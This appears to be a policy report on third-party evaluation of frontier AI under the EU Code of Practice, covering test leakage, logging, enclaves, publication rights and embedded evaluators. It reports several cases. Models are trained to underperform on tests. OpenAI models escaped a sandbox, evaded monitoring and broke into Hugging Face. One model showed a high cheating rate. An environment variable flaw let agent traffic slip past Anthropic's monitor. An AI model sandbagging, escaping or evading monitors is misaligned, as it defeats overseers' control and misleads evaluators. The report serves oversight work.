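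In tests of dangerous abilities, a falling score is the bigger worry because it makes the model look safer. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who knows the tests could train a model to underperform on them, or to behave safely only on them. This can also happen by accident if logged prompts end up in the training data.

Knowing the test method can be enough for an AI company to game an evaluation. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars used steering wheel position, speed and other signs to detect an emissions test and lower their emissions during it. An AI company wouldn't need the model to detect the test, because the company usually knows when testing takes place and controls the system throughout.

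Leaking some tests could also do harm even if nobody trains a model on them, because questions about weapons or attacks on infrastructure may contain information that governments want to keep secret.

The makers of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, keep a fully hidden set of tasks that they don't send through companies' APIs. OpenAI's o3 was tested only on a "semi-private" set, which the test's makers accept may leak. Some companies offer customers "zero data retention", a promise not to keep customers' prompts, but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether evaluators get this option or how anyone could verify it.

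An evaluator can still look for signs of a leak afterwards. It randomly splits 200 tasks in half, tests the current model on one half, and runs all 200 on the next model. If the new model solves 70 of the previously used tasks and 50 of the held-back tasks, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. If it solves 63 and 57, chance would produce a gap at least that large almost half the time. The check uses up the held-back tasks, though, and it cannot detect whether a company read the tests and made other use of them.

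### When the provider wants to log everything

Providers have reason to monitor evaluators' accounts. Someone could steal the credentials, or query the model systematically to train a copy of it (distillation). A malicious user could also get help with an attack from a helpful-only version. Bucknall and colleagues accept that a provider may need assurance during testing that an evaluator is staying within the agreed limits.

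The RUSI report's measures against theft include logging and reviewing sessions, and reviewing query patterns to prevent reconstruction of a model's capabilities. Under the Code, a provider needs the evaluator's permission to store or analyse the content of pre-release tests for these purposes, so adopting the RUSI controls does not by itself ensure compliance.

The least intrusive solution is for the provider to monitor usage without reading the content. Read naturally, "inputs and/or outputs" does not cover the time of a request, the account that sent it or the amount of text. In the earlier example of 50 hacking tasks with ten attempts at each, if each attempt uses 400,000 tokens, a full run uses 200 million tokens and a rerun brings the total to 400 million. The provider can set an alarm at 500 million tokens and another for logins from an unexpected place.

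A cap of this kind also protects the parameters. Appendix 4.3 suggests limiting the rate of output so that nobody can smuggle a model out through an interface. At about four bytes per token, 400 million tokens come to 1.6 gigabytes, which is less than 0.2% of a model whose parameters fill a terabyte. The provider can therefore set the limit above what the evaluator needs and still make this kind of theft impractical. The cap is a weaker defence against distillation, which needs far less data.

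Usage figures won't reveal a stolen account that asks only a few dangerous questions. For that, someone needs a record of the content, and there are several ways to keep one without giving it to the provider:

- **The evaluator keeps the log.** Each day it sends the provider a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. After an incident, the evaluator hands over the relevant log and the provider checks it against the hash. The provider can compare the number of entries with its own count of requests to see whether any are missing.
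- **The provider keeps an encrypted log.** The evaluator or a third party holds the key and releases it only for reasons that the contract lists, such as evidence of a stolen password.
- **A neutral intermediary sees everything.** It tells each side only what that side needs to know. Bucknall and colleagues think this could work without new technology, but companies would have to give up some control and both sides would have to trust the intermediary.

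The first option is enough for most evaluations and adds little work, because evaluators need good records anyway. It fails if a dishonest evaluator deletes the log, though the missing log would be evidence against the evaluator. The provider could reasonably insist on the second option for a helpful-only version of a model with strong biology skills.

Safety filters need separate treatment because a filter that scans each prompt before allowing or blocking it is arguably analysing test inputs. An evaluator testing the finished product wants the filter to work, so it should permit automatic filtering but not permit staff to review or keep flagged prompts.

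There is also a case for letting the provider see more. After an audit by ARC (now METR), Anthropic said in 2023 that it could have helped the auditors find worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the company could instead give evaluators more information about the model, even if the evaluators then spend time rediscovering things the company already knows. An evaluator can get much of the benefit of both approaches by sharing a few practice tasks that don't count towards the score. The provider's engineers can use these to find faulty tools or badly chosen settings without seeing the real test.

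### Four ways to deliver access

Measure 3.5 lists four ways to give evaluators access after release. The Code has no such list for pre-release testing, but the first three would work there too.

| Channel | What the evaluator can do | What the provider risks | What happens to the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | Send prompts and read outputs, and more if the provider builds the functions | Distillation and stolen credentials | Every prompt reaches the provider's servers |
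| On-premise access | Study internals if the provider allows it, without taking a copy | Visitors near sensitive systems, though staff can supervise them | The evaluator brings its tests onto the provider's machines |
| Hardware from the provider | Depends on whether the machine holds the model or only connects to it | Theft or tampering, if the machine holds the model | They can stay offline, if the evaluator trusts the machine |
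| Parameters available for public download | Run, inspect and fine-tune the model freely | Anyone can do the same, and the provider cannot take the model back | They never leave the evaluator's computers |

The access channel that best protects the evaluator's tests protects the provider least. For most closed models the provider will choose an API, which will usually satisfy Measure 3.5, because the measure covers model versions and their chains-of-thought but not activations or gradients. A provider that has already published its parameters loses nothing by pointing evaluators to the download, but it must still share any unpublished helpful-only version with the evaluators it selects.

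The Code describes the second channel as "on-premise access (including transport)" without further explanation. This probably means that evaluators visit the provider, which pays for their travel, since the access has to be free. On-site work is best suited to studying a model's internals. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) calls it the preferred format but currently unfeasible.

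They also discuss "de facto white-box" access, the kind of remote interface described earlier that allows any analysis but no copying. This would give a remote evaluator most of the benefits of a visit, but it doesn't protect the tests, because everything still runs on the provider's machines.

### How a secure enclave hides both the model and the test

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a computer chip. It encrypts the data in memory, so that even the operator of the machine cannot read what is being processed. An evaluation in an enclave could work like this:

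1. The provider and the evaluator agree on a program that loads the model, runs the tests and releases only certain results. Both inspect its code.
2. The enclave loads the program and produces a signed statement of exactly which code is running. This is called remote attestation.
3. Both sides check the signature and compare the statement with the program they agreed on. If a single line differs, they stop.
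4. The provider sends the encrypted parameters, and the evaluator sends its encrypted prompts. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
5. The program runs the tests and releases the agreed results.
6. The enclave shuts down and erases the parameters and prompts from its memory.

*Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports a pilot of this approach by AVERI, Google, Singapore's AI safety institute and two other organisations. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on part of AILuminate, a private set of safety prompts, using privacy software called PySyft on an NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud. Google did not see the prompts, and the evaluators did not see the model's parameters or the code that runs it. According to the paper, this was probably the first test to combine one organisation's frontier-class proprietary model with another's closed benchmark.

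This clearly improves on an earlier demonstration, which Bucknall and colleagues criticised because the evaluator could see the model's architecture. It also makes it hard for a large provider to say that private tests on a proprietary model are technically impossible. Several limits remain.

The first concerns who owns the hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that users still have to trust the cloud company to guard the hardware against physical attacks. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators had to trust it not to tamper with the chips, although they did not have to rely on its promise not to log their prompts. Using a third party's cloud would remove this conflict of interest, but Google would then have to trust the third party with its model.

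Attestation also proves which program ran, but it doesn't prove that the model tested is the one customers will get. The provider could address this by publishing a hash of the tested model's parameters and showing that the released model's hash matches. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a simpler first step, which is to give each version an arbitrary identification number. The number reveals nothing about the model, but this method still depends on the provider's honesty.

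Fixed lists of prompts are the easiest tests to run in an enclave. A hacking test in which the model uses tools for hours needs a practice network, and every connection out of the enclave is a place where information could leak. If the enclave releases only a final score, nobody can read the transcripts to see whether a broken tool caused the failures. The program should therefore release full transcripts to the evaluator, even though the model's answers may reveal some of the provider's secrets.

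Other methods solve parts of the problem. A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider prove that a score came from a particular model without revealing the parameters, but the auditing schemes that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed assume that the provider can see the test. Differential privacy adds random noise to results so they reveal little about any single item in a dataset. This is useful for questions about training data, but less suitable when an evaluator is looking for one rare and dangerous answer. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no cryptographic method that could prove that an API operator keeps no logs.

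For now, an enclave suits a valuable set of fixed questions that the evaluator wants to reuse for years. Most other pre-release tests will still depend on an API and a contract.

### What companies objected to during drafting

Microsoft and Google both raised security and trade secrets while the Code was being written. Their position papers carry no author's name, but the German parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister) identifies the senders. The register's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025) lists two papers that Microsoft Deutschland sent to the economics ministry in February and April 2025, and its *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025) lists one that Google Germany sent to the finance ministry in February.

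Microsoft's first paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, objected to giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access after release. It argued that the normal practice was to give selected assessors access under strict security and confidentiality rules. The final Code largely reflects this position. It no longer includes the phrase "non-restrictive", and providers select the evaluators and may set security measures.

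The second paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, asked for external assessment to be optional and for less emphasis on white-box and grey-box access. Microsoft wanted the Code to encourage assessment before release only if three conditions were met: the model posed additional risks, the provider lacked the expertise to assess them, and it could find qualified assessors. The final exemptions roughly match the first and third conditions but not the second, so a signatory with excellent internal experts still needs external ones. The final Code also still lists activations and gradients as possible forms of access, qualified by "as appropriate".

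Google warned in *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* that mandatory third-party risk assessments could expose sensitive intellectual property and create bottlenecks. It still worried about "requirements that expose trade secrets" when it announced it would sign the final Code, according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI code of practice*. By contrast, Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft among others, welcomed improvements in the protection of trade secrets.

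Tlaie and Farrell point out that other industries already give outsiders access to confidential information. Auditors of the largest online platforms can see source code under the EU's Digital Services Act, and assessors of high-risk medical devices often review algorithms and training data. Tlaie and Farrell accept that the infrastructure for external AI assessments is immature, but argue that waiting would let poor practices become entrenched.

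The trade-secret objection is strongest for training data and architectural details, which a competitor could use immediately and an evaluator could reveal by accident. It is much weaker for a helpful-only version behind an API, where the main danger is misuse. Confidentiality agreements protect reasonably well against leaks, as do vetting and usage limits against misuse. Neither danger justifies refusing all deeper access, particularly now that Google has helped show that a proprietary model can be run on someone else's private test.

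### What a workable agreement covers

A confidentiality agreement must protect the provider's secrets without preventing the evaluator from reaching and defending a conclusion. The clauses in the last column do not meet this requirement.

| Subject | A workable clause | A clause that makes the evaluation worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | Lists specific items, such as architecture and release dates, and excludes findings about risk | Everything the evaluator learns is confidential |
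| Test inputs and outputs | No storage or analysis without permission for a stated purpose, and no training | The provider may use the data "to improve its services" |
| Monitoring | Usage figures, with listed reasons for opening full logs | Unlimited logging "for security" |
| Choice of tests | A general description in advance, with room for open-ended testing | The provider approves every test |
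| Staff | Written vetting criteria, a deadline and the right to name a replacement | The provider can exclude anyone without giving a reason |
| Breaches | Both sides report them within a fixed number of hours | Only the evaluator is liable, without limit |
| Records | The evaluator deletes company secrets but keeps its tests, transcripts and notes | The evaluator destroys everything when access ends |
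| Work for others | The evaluator may not use the provider's secrets elsewhere | The evaluator may not test competitors' models |
| The AI Office | The evaluator may speak to it freely, since its officials have their own duty of secrecy | The evaluator needs the provider's consent first |

The definition of confidential information deserves the most attention. If it covers everything learned during testing, the company can keep secret even a finding that its model can help build a weapon, and the rest of the contract hardly matters. The agreement should also let the evaluator publish which version of the model it tested, when it did so, and how much access it had. Rights to redact or delay a report should be in a separate clause that limits them.

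The RUSI report recommends "data destruction requirements", and a provider can fairly ask an evaluator to delete internal documents. But if the evaluator also deletes its transcripts, it has no evidence if the provider later disputes the result. A sensible compromise is to store the transcripts encrypted and offline for a fixed period.

The same report recommends "IP non-compete clauses". These need to be worded narrowly, because an evaluator barred from working on rival models will lose most of its income and depend on one company. The Code lists contractual safeguards as one way to keep an evaluator independent. If a provider insists on a broad non-compete clause or on approving every test, its evaluator may therefore no longer count as independent, and the provider may not have met its own commitment to external evaluation.

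## Publishing findings without the provider's control

An evaluator with deep access, the right version of the model and plenty of time may still be unable to publish its findings. Under the Code, its freedom to publish depends on how it got access. Evaluators who test a model before release can influence the decision to release it, but they have much weaker publication rights than those who test it afterwards.

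| | Pre-release evaluation | Post-release access |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the terms | Measure 7.4 and the evaluator's contract | Measure 3.5 and the company's public disclosure procedure |
| Longest delay the company can impose | No limit in the Code | 30 business days, save in exceptional cases |
| Protection from retaliation for publishing | None in the Code | Yes, if the evaluator meets five conditions |

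### Why Measure 7.4 is not a right to publish

Under Measure 7.4, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a signatory includes any available reports from its external evaluators in the Model Report it gives the AI Office. It does so only as far as this respects existing confidentiality obligations and lets the evaluators "maintain control over the publication of their findings".

The measure limits what the company may do with an evaluator's report. For example, if the evaluator wants to publish in a journal first, the company should not put the report on its website in the meantime. The measure doesn't cover cases where the evaluator wants to publish and the company objects.

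An evaluator could argue for a broader reading on the grounds that it can only "maintain" control it already has, so a company that takes this control away by contract defeats the purpose of the measure. The Code also defines an independent evaluator as one that reaches its conclusions free from the company's control, and mentions contractual safeguards as a way to ensure this.

However, the wording favours the company. Measure 7.4 preserves "existing" confidentiality obligations, and a contract that the evaluator signed before testing creates one. Appendix 3.5 requires evaluators to agree to protect commercially confidential information if they need access to it. A company can also keep a finished report secret without having controlled how the evaluator reached its conclusions. Since the Code sets no maximum delay for pre-release findings, a contract could let the company hold back a report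 for a year without breaking any express promise.

If external evaluators can't publish their findings, the public may have to rely on the company's own account. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summary of the Model Report if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. It includes a high-level description of the risk assessment results. Measure 10.2 doesn't mention the external evaluators' reports, so a company could probably leave them out.

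An evaluator can partly avoid the provider's control over publication by repeating its tests after the model's release. If the provider grants it free access under Measure 3.5, it can publish the new results under that measure's better publication terms. It should keep separate records of the two rounds of testing so that it can show that the new report contains nothing confidential. Retesting doesn't help with findings that depend on internal documents or on a version that the provider never released.

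### Five conditions for protection after release

Under Measure 3.5, signatories promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against external evaluators for testing a model or publishing findings. Suing an evaluator over a paper would be legal retaliation, and closing its account would be technical retaliation. The promise holds as long as the evaluators meet these conditions:

1. They do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the company expressly permits it. An evaluator that slows the service by accident keeps its protection, but one that wants to test an overload should ask first.
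2. They do not intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they do access such data, they collect only what they need, do not pass it on and delete it as soon as the law allows.
3. They do not intentionally do anything with their access that seriously endangers the public. They can test a hacking agent on a practice network, but not on a hospital.
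4. They do not use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others in the supply chain. "Pay us or we publish" is a threat. Publishing on a date that an agreed policy allows is not.
5. They follow the company's public procedure for responsible vulnerability disclosure.

The word "intentionally" matters most for tests of AI agents, which can do things nobody asked for. If an agent leaves the practice network and attacks a real website, the evaluator can argue that the attack was unintended. The company might reply that giving a capable agent open internet access was reckless. The evaluator has the better argument because recklessness is not intention, but agreeing on the network settings in writing beforehand would be safer.

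As part of the condition on disclosure, the company's procedure must specify "at least" that the company cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless a longer period is exceptionally necessary. The procedure can contain other rules, such as where to send a report or how to encrypt it, but a rule requiring the company's approval before any paper is published would contradict this limit.

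It is less clear which findings have to go through the procedure. "Vulnerability disclosure" is a term from computer security, where researchers report a flaw privately so that the maker can fix it before criminals learn of it. That description fits a new way around a model's refusals, but not a finding that the model is unusually persuasive, because there is no single flaw to fix. The evaluator could argue that it may publish such a result at once. But Measure 3.5 applies the limit to "findings" in general, so a cautious evaluator would report everything and wait.

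If a company breaks these promises, the evaluator would probably have to complain to the AI Office rather than ask a court to enforce the 30-day limit, because the Code is voluntary and the evaluator is not a party to it. If the access agreement repeated the limit and the ban on retaliation, the evaluator could enforce them as contract terms.

### A worked example of the 30-day limit

Suppose a university group with post-release access to a model discovers a style of prompt that gets past the model's refusals on hacking. The group emails the provider a description and several transcripts on Monday 11 January 2027.

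| Date in 2027 | What happens | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The group reports the finding | The 30 business days start |
| 15 January | The company acknowledges the email | None, since the company already had the findings |
| 1 February | The group reports a separate weakness | This finding has its own period, which ends on 15 March |
| 12 February | The company fixes the weakness in hacking refusals | The group can ask to publish early |
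| 22 February | The 30th business day for the hacking finding | The last day on which the company can hold it back |
| 23 February | The group publishes the hacking finding | It leaves out the other weakness unless the company agrees |

The Code doesn't define "business days". The table counts every weekday after the day of the report. An American company might exclude two US public holidays, on 18 January and 15 February, and arrive at 24 February. The group can avoid a dispute over the date by stating it in its first email.

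That email must also give enough information for the company to be "made aware of the findings". Saying only that the group has found "something serious" probably isn't enough, but the group doesn't need to send a finished paper. If each new draft restarted the waiting period, a company could delay publication indefinitely by asking for more detail.

Six weeks is a reasonable time to fix a flaw, but it is long compared with the pace of releases. METR's summaries of Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 appeared three weeks apart. A finding that a company holds back for the full six weeks may therefore appear after customers have moved on to a newer model.

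### When the company asks for more time

A company can delay publication beyond 30 business days if this is "exceptionally necessary", for example because disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk. Measure 3.5 doesn't specify who decides whether a delay is necessary. In practice the company decides first, because it runs the procedure. An evaluator that disagrees can wait, or it can publish without knowing whether it is still protected. The AI Office may later disagree with the company, but Measure 3.5 provides no quick way to get a ruling.

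The wording rules out bad publicity before a product launch or the loss of a customer as reasons for delay, because neither increases systemic risk. "A longer timeline" also suggests that the delay will end, so the company should give a new date and explain what it will do by then.

A company that claims the exception may also have to carry out a new full risk assessment, because if publishing a finding would materially increase the risk of, say, a biological attack, the model has a serious weakness. The company can't easily tell the AI Office that nothing has changed while telling the evaluator that the finding is too dangerous to publish.

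This is a good check on a company that takes its reporting duties seriously, but it is weak if the company never tells the AI Office about the finding. An evaluator asked for more time should therefore request the reasons in writing and consider informing the AI Office itself.

Evaluators and providers can often avoid a dispute over publication by separating the conclusion from the dangerous details. Suppose an evaluator gets past a model's biology safeguards in 40 of 50 attempts. Publishing the prompts before the provider has fixed the problem could help an attacker. The success rate, the model version and the date of the report would be much less useful to an attacker, and publishing them would warn customers and other researchers. The provider may have grounds to delay the prompts for longer, but it will struggle to show that delaying the rest is necessary.

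Delaying publication longer may achieve little for models that anyone can download, because the company can't fix the copies people already have. It matters more whether evaluators publish the most dangerous details at all.

### Three hard cases

The Code doesn't define "technical retaliation". Cutting off an evaluator's account halfway through a test because of a critical paper is a clear example, as is quietly lowering the evaluator's usage limits. It is less clear whether refusing to renew expired access counts.

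The company can argue that it must give access only to an "adequate number" of evaluators and that nobody is entitled to a permanent place. It can also point to Measure 8.3, under which one sign of a healthy risk culture is that the company does not retaliate against people who report risks they learned about through their work for it. That measure covers "any direct or indirect detrimental action", whereas Measure 3.5 covers only legal and technical retaliation, so the drafters evidently could have made Measure 3.5 broader.

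Withdrawing access is the most obvious technical way to punish an evaluator, and letting an account lapse has the same effect as closing it. The test should be whether the company refused access because of the publication. The selection criteria that signatories must publish are useful evidence. If an evaluator met them last year and still meets them, and the company rejects it a month after a critical paper while accepting less experienced applicants, the rejection needs a convincing explanation. If a new applicant is better qualified, the refusal is probably not retaliation.

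Many researchers find flaws through a normal subscription. The promise not to retaliate protects "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means those who received access under Measure 3.5. On that reading, a company could close a paying customer's account over a paper without breaking the promise.

The case for a broader reading is strong for downloads but uncertain for subscriptions. The definition of "independent external" depends on a person's relationship with the company, not on how they got access. Measure 3.5 also treats a public download as a way of providing access, and people who download a model are not selected. It would be odd to protect them but not a researcher who ran the same tests through a subscription. A researcher with a subscription would still be safer applying for access under Measure 3.5 before testing, and should follow the disclosure procedure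 in any case.

**The findings concern an unreleased model.** Measure 3.5 applies to models on the market, so neither the 30-business-day limit nor the ban on retaliation covers findings about an unreleased one. Extending the limit to pre-release evaluations without other changes could let an evaluator reveal a model before its provider announces it. For example, METR dated its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September 2026. If it had shared them with Anthropic that day, the limit would have expired on 4 November, five days before the model's release.

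A code name can solve part of this problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out four days before Mythos 5.2. After the release, METR explained that "Model 3 Early" in the report was the early version it had tested. Evaluators most need such an arrangement when a company keeps a model for internal use, because a contract that allows publication only after release would then keep the findings secret forever.

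### How future access can influence a report

A company can influence what an evaluator publishes without making threats. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes an imaginary evaluator who worries that the company won't hire him or invite him back unless his report is glowing. He writes a favourable report, though nobody asked him to.

This pressure is strongest before release, because no outsider can test an unreleased model without the company's consent. The Code doesn't stop a signatory from choosing a different evaluator next time. The signatory must explain to the AI Office why the evaluator it picked is qualified, but it doesn't have to explain why it dropped another.

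Refusing payment doesn't remove the pressure on an evaluator. METR evaluated three Claude models in autumn 2026 under an unpaid agreement, but it could still have lost access to the next model. METR has published unwelcome findings, including that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. But it is hard to tell from published reports how much worries about losing access matter, because the public can't see what evaluators decided to leave out.

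Bak-Coleman also criticises how evaluators disclose their ties to companies. Under the checklist in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, evaluators disclose whether staff on an evaluation simultaneously work for the provider or a direct competitor, but not whether they have just left the company or have a job offer from it. According to Bak-Coleman, one evaluator on METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet the answer on the checklist was "No". By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

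The criticism of that question is fair, although AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts of interest. Readers could learn about the job talks from METR's own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. Disclosure does less to address the fear of losing access, because nearly every pre-release evaluator could truthfully report the same conflict.

Companies could reduce this pressure by promising evaluators access to several future models regardless of their findings, and by giving written reasons if they later withdraw it. Using more than one evaluator for each risk would also help, because if one left out a serious problem, another might report it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report, but only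 for evaluators who work inside companies.

### What AEF-1 adds

The AI Evaluator Forum published the AEF-1 standard on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies and evaluates AI systems, founded the forum and chairs it. METR staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), and SecureBio co-developed it.

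SecureBio explains how it applies the standard to its own work:

- It controls the analysis, interpretation and wording of its public reports.
- It shows a report to the company in advance, so that the company can identify confidential business information for redaction.
- The company has no authority to redact results in order to conceal the model's performance or unfavourable findings.
- If there are redactions, the report indicates whether they materially affect the conclusions.
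- If SecureBio considers its access insufficient, it says so in the report.

These terms fill some of the gaps in the Code. Measure 3.5 limits how long a company can delay a paper, and SecureBio's terms restrict what the company may remove from it. An evaluator that wants to publish freely needs both protections, because Measure 3.5 doesn't address removals and SecureBio's terms set no deadline for the company's review.

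AEF-1 is also voluntary, and evaluators wrote it. A company that has never agreed to it can offer worse terms, and the evaluator must then decide whether to decline the work. The standard is most useful in negotiations, because an evaluator can present the terms as the norm in the field rather than as a special demand.

### The terms evaluators have accepted

Published reports show that evaluators have accepted quite different terms. METR's disclosures are especially useful because they cover two companies.

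| Evaluation | What the company could do | What the evaluator could do |
|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5 (2025) | Approve the report and have material redacted | Keep its conclusions and tone unchanged, by its own account |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Approve the report, and block conclusions that depended on non-public information | Publish anything that depended only on public information |
| METR, Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 (2026) | Review and edit METR's draft summary | Approve or reject the final text |
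| SecureBio, its general practice (2026) | Identify confidential business information for redaction | Control the write-up and publish its own report |

Replying for METR in an online discussion, Sato listed three redactions for GPT-5. METR had removed details and wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had shared with OpenAI. Sato said that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. The list lets readers judge whether the missing material matters, and the exact wording of a company's assurances might matter to some.

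The terms for GPT-5.6 Sol were much the same as those for GPT-5. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that the review was only a check for confidential information and intellectual property, and METR changed none of its conclusions because of it. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

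That warning is justified. OpenAI seems to have used its power with restraint, but an informal understanding protects evaluators least when a finding is most damaging, because the company then has the most reason to enforce the contract. It is also unclear why a communications team would need to approve a check for trade secrets.

Anthropic's terms look more intrusive in that Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft of each summary before it appeared in the system card. They also look less intrusive because METR had to approve the final text, so Anthropic couldn't attribute to METR a conclusion that METR rejected. METR described these terms in the same words for Mythos 5.1 and, three weeks later, for Opus 5.5, so they seem to be standard. The published notes don't show what Anthropic changed, if anything, so a reader can't tell whether METR first wrote "unlikely" or agreed to it in negotiation.

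None of METR's notes on these evaluations mentions a deadline for the company's review. The summaries of the Claude models came out on release day, which suggests the reviews were quick, but the company might have taken longer to review a more alarming result.

### How much review a company needs

Evaluators have good reasons to show a company their report before publishing it. METR itself supports some review, because companies can share technical details more freely if they know those details won't be published by accident. An evaluator may not realise, for example, that a remark about memory use reveals how the company built the model. A company may also need time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it, and its engineers can point out factual mistakes, such as a low score caused by a faulty setting.

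Some details should stay out of public reports. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) summarises a proposal by its Canadian counterpart for "maximum transparency" with a few exceptions. Evaluators would withhold sensitive material, such as weapons-related test sets and effective ways around safeguards. This prevents misuse and keeps the test questions out of training data.

The provider's reasons for wanting control over publication justify different powers, but none justifies a general veto. The provider has to identify its own trade secrets, since nobody else knows them all. If a finding reveals an unfixed flaw, the provider needs time to fix it before publication, but not control over the text. Others can decide which biological details are too dangerous to publish. SecureBio, for example, uses an existing list of material that models should refuse to provide, or consults experts from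 universities, civil society and governments.

The case against broader review is that the company has a commercial interest in the result. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, criticising a system in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". External evaluation is meant to prevent this, but a company that can edit the report still influences its own assessment.

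A provider's edits can make a report misleading even if every remaining statement is true. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* explains that readers need to know an evaluation's purpose and the kind of use it represents, such as typical or malicious use. Suppose a report finds that a model completed 40% of dangerous tasks. If the provider leaves that score unchanged but removes the fact that the tested version still had its refusal training, readers will take 40% as the model's limit.

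### Contract terms that decide the matter

Before release, the contract largely determines what the evaluator can publish. These terms deserve the most attention:

- **Scope of review.** The company may request redactions only for items on a written list, such as the model's architecture, unannounced products and unfixed flaws. It may suggest factual corrections, which the evaluator is free to reject. It may not edit conclusions, scores or tone.
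- **Deadline.** The company has a fixed number of days to respond, after which the evaluator may publish. There is also a final date that applies even if the company postpones or cancels the release.
- **Marking of redactions.** The report shows where the redactions are, what kind of information they cover and whether any conclusion depends on it.
- **Refused access.** The evaluator may state which versions, information and kinds of access it requested but didn't receive.

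METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows why marking redactions matters. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still can't check the missing evidence, but they know how much of the assessment they have to take on trust.

The right to disclose refused access is easy to overlook. Without it, a company could refuse to provide activations and then redact the sentence in which the evaluator reports the refusal. Readers would see a clean result and assume the evaluator had everything it needed.

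The deadline has to fit the release schedule. Suppose a company plans to release a model on Monday 14 June 2027, and the evaluator delivers its report on Friday 4 June. The company can request redactions from 7 to 11 June, the same five business days in which it decides whether to release the model. The evaluator publishes on 14 June, when customers are deciding whether to use the model. If the company postpones the release, the contract could use the limit of 30 business days from Measure 3.5. That period would end on 16 July, and the evaluator could publish its conclusions under a code name from 19 July.

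The provider and the evaluator may still disagree about whether a particular sentence reveals a trade secret. They can appoint a neutral expert in advance to settle such disputes within a few days, and the evaluator can publish the undisputed parts in the meantime.

An evaluator that contributes a summary to the company's system card should keep the right to publish its own report. SecureBio publishes its own reports where public disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. If the company shortens the summary or places it under a reassuring heading, readers can compare it with the evaluator's report.

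## Placing evaluators inside the company

An evaluator with a good contract still sees only the model version, documents and answers that the company sends. In an embedded evaluation, the evaluator works inside the company. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026, the AI Office defines this as giving qualified independent evaluators "employee-like access" to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documentation over an extended period. Inspectors of banks, nuclear plants and food factories have long worked on site, but the first embedded evaluation of a leading AI company took place only in March 2026.

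### What evaluators can see from inside

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped their sandbox, evaded the company's monitoring and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An "internal-only research model" had the largest confirmed role, as Andrš notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026). As Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught this, because the harm came much earlier. Many risks also depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself.

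| What the evaluator can examine | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Internal-only models | What the company's strongest models can do before a release, or without one |
| Training checkpoints, rewards and data | Whether training rewarded the model for deception or for getting round rules |
| Monitoring systems | Whether monitors cover all the AI agents at work in the company, and whether anyone follows up their warnings |
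| Incident records | Which failures the company has already had, and how it responded |
| Staff | Whether daily practice matches the written policy |

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the March pilot. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing one environment variable, a setting that programs read when they run, caused the system to misclassify the agents' traffic, so that traffic was much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

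Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions it reads. A remote evaluator who tests a copy of the monitor on a set of transcripts will confirm that figure. But if a wrong setting at the company keeps 40% of the harmful actions from reaching the monitor, the company catches only 90% of the remaining 60%, or 54%. The evaluator could not discover this by running more tests on the copy.

Working on site does not guarantee good access. In July and August, METR and the research organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could ask how OpenAI had put its datasets together and request a fuller set of transcripts, but they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

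### Which risks need it

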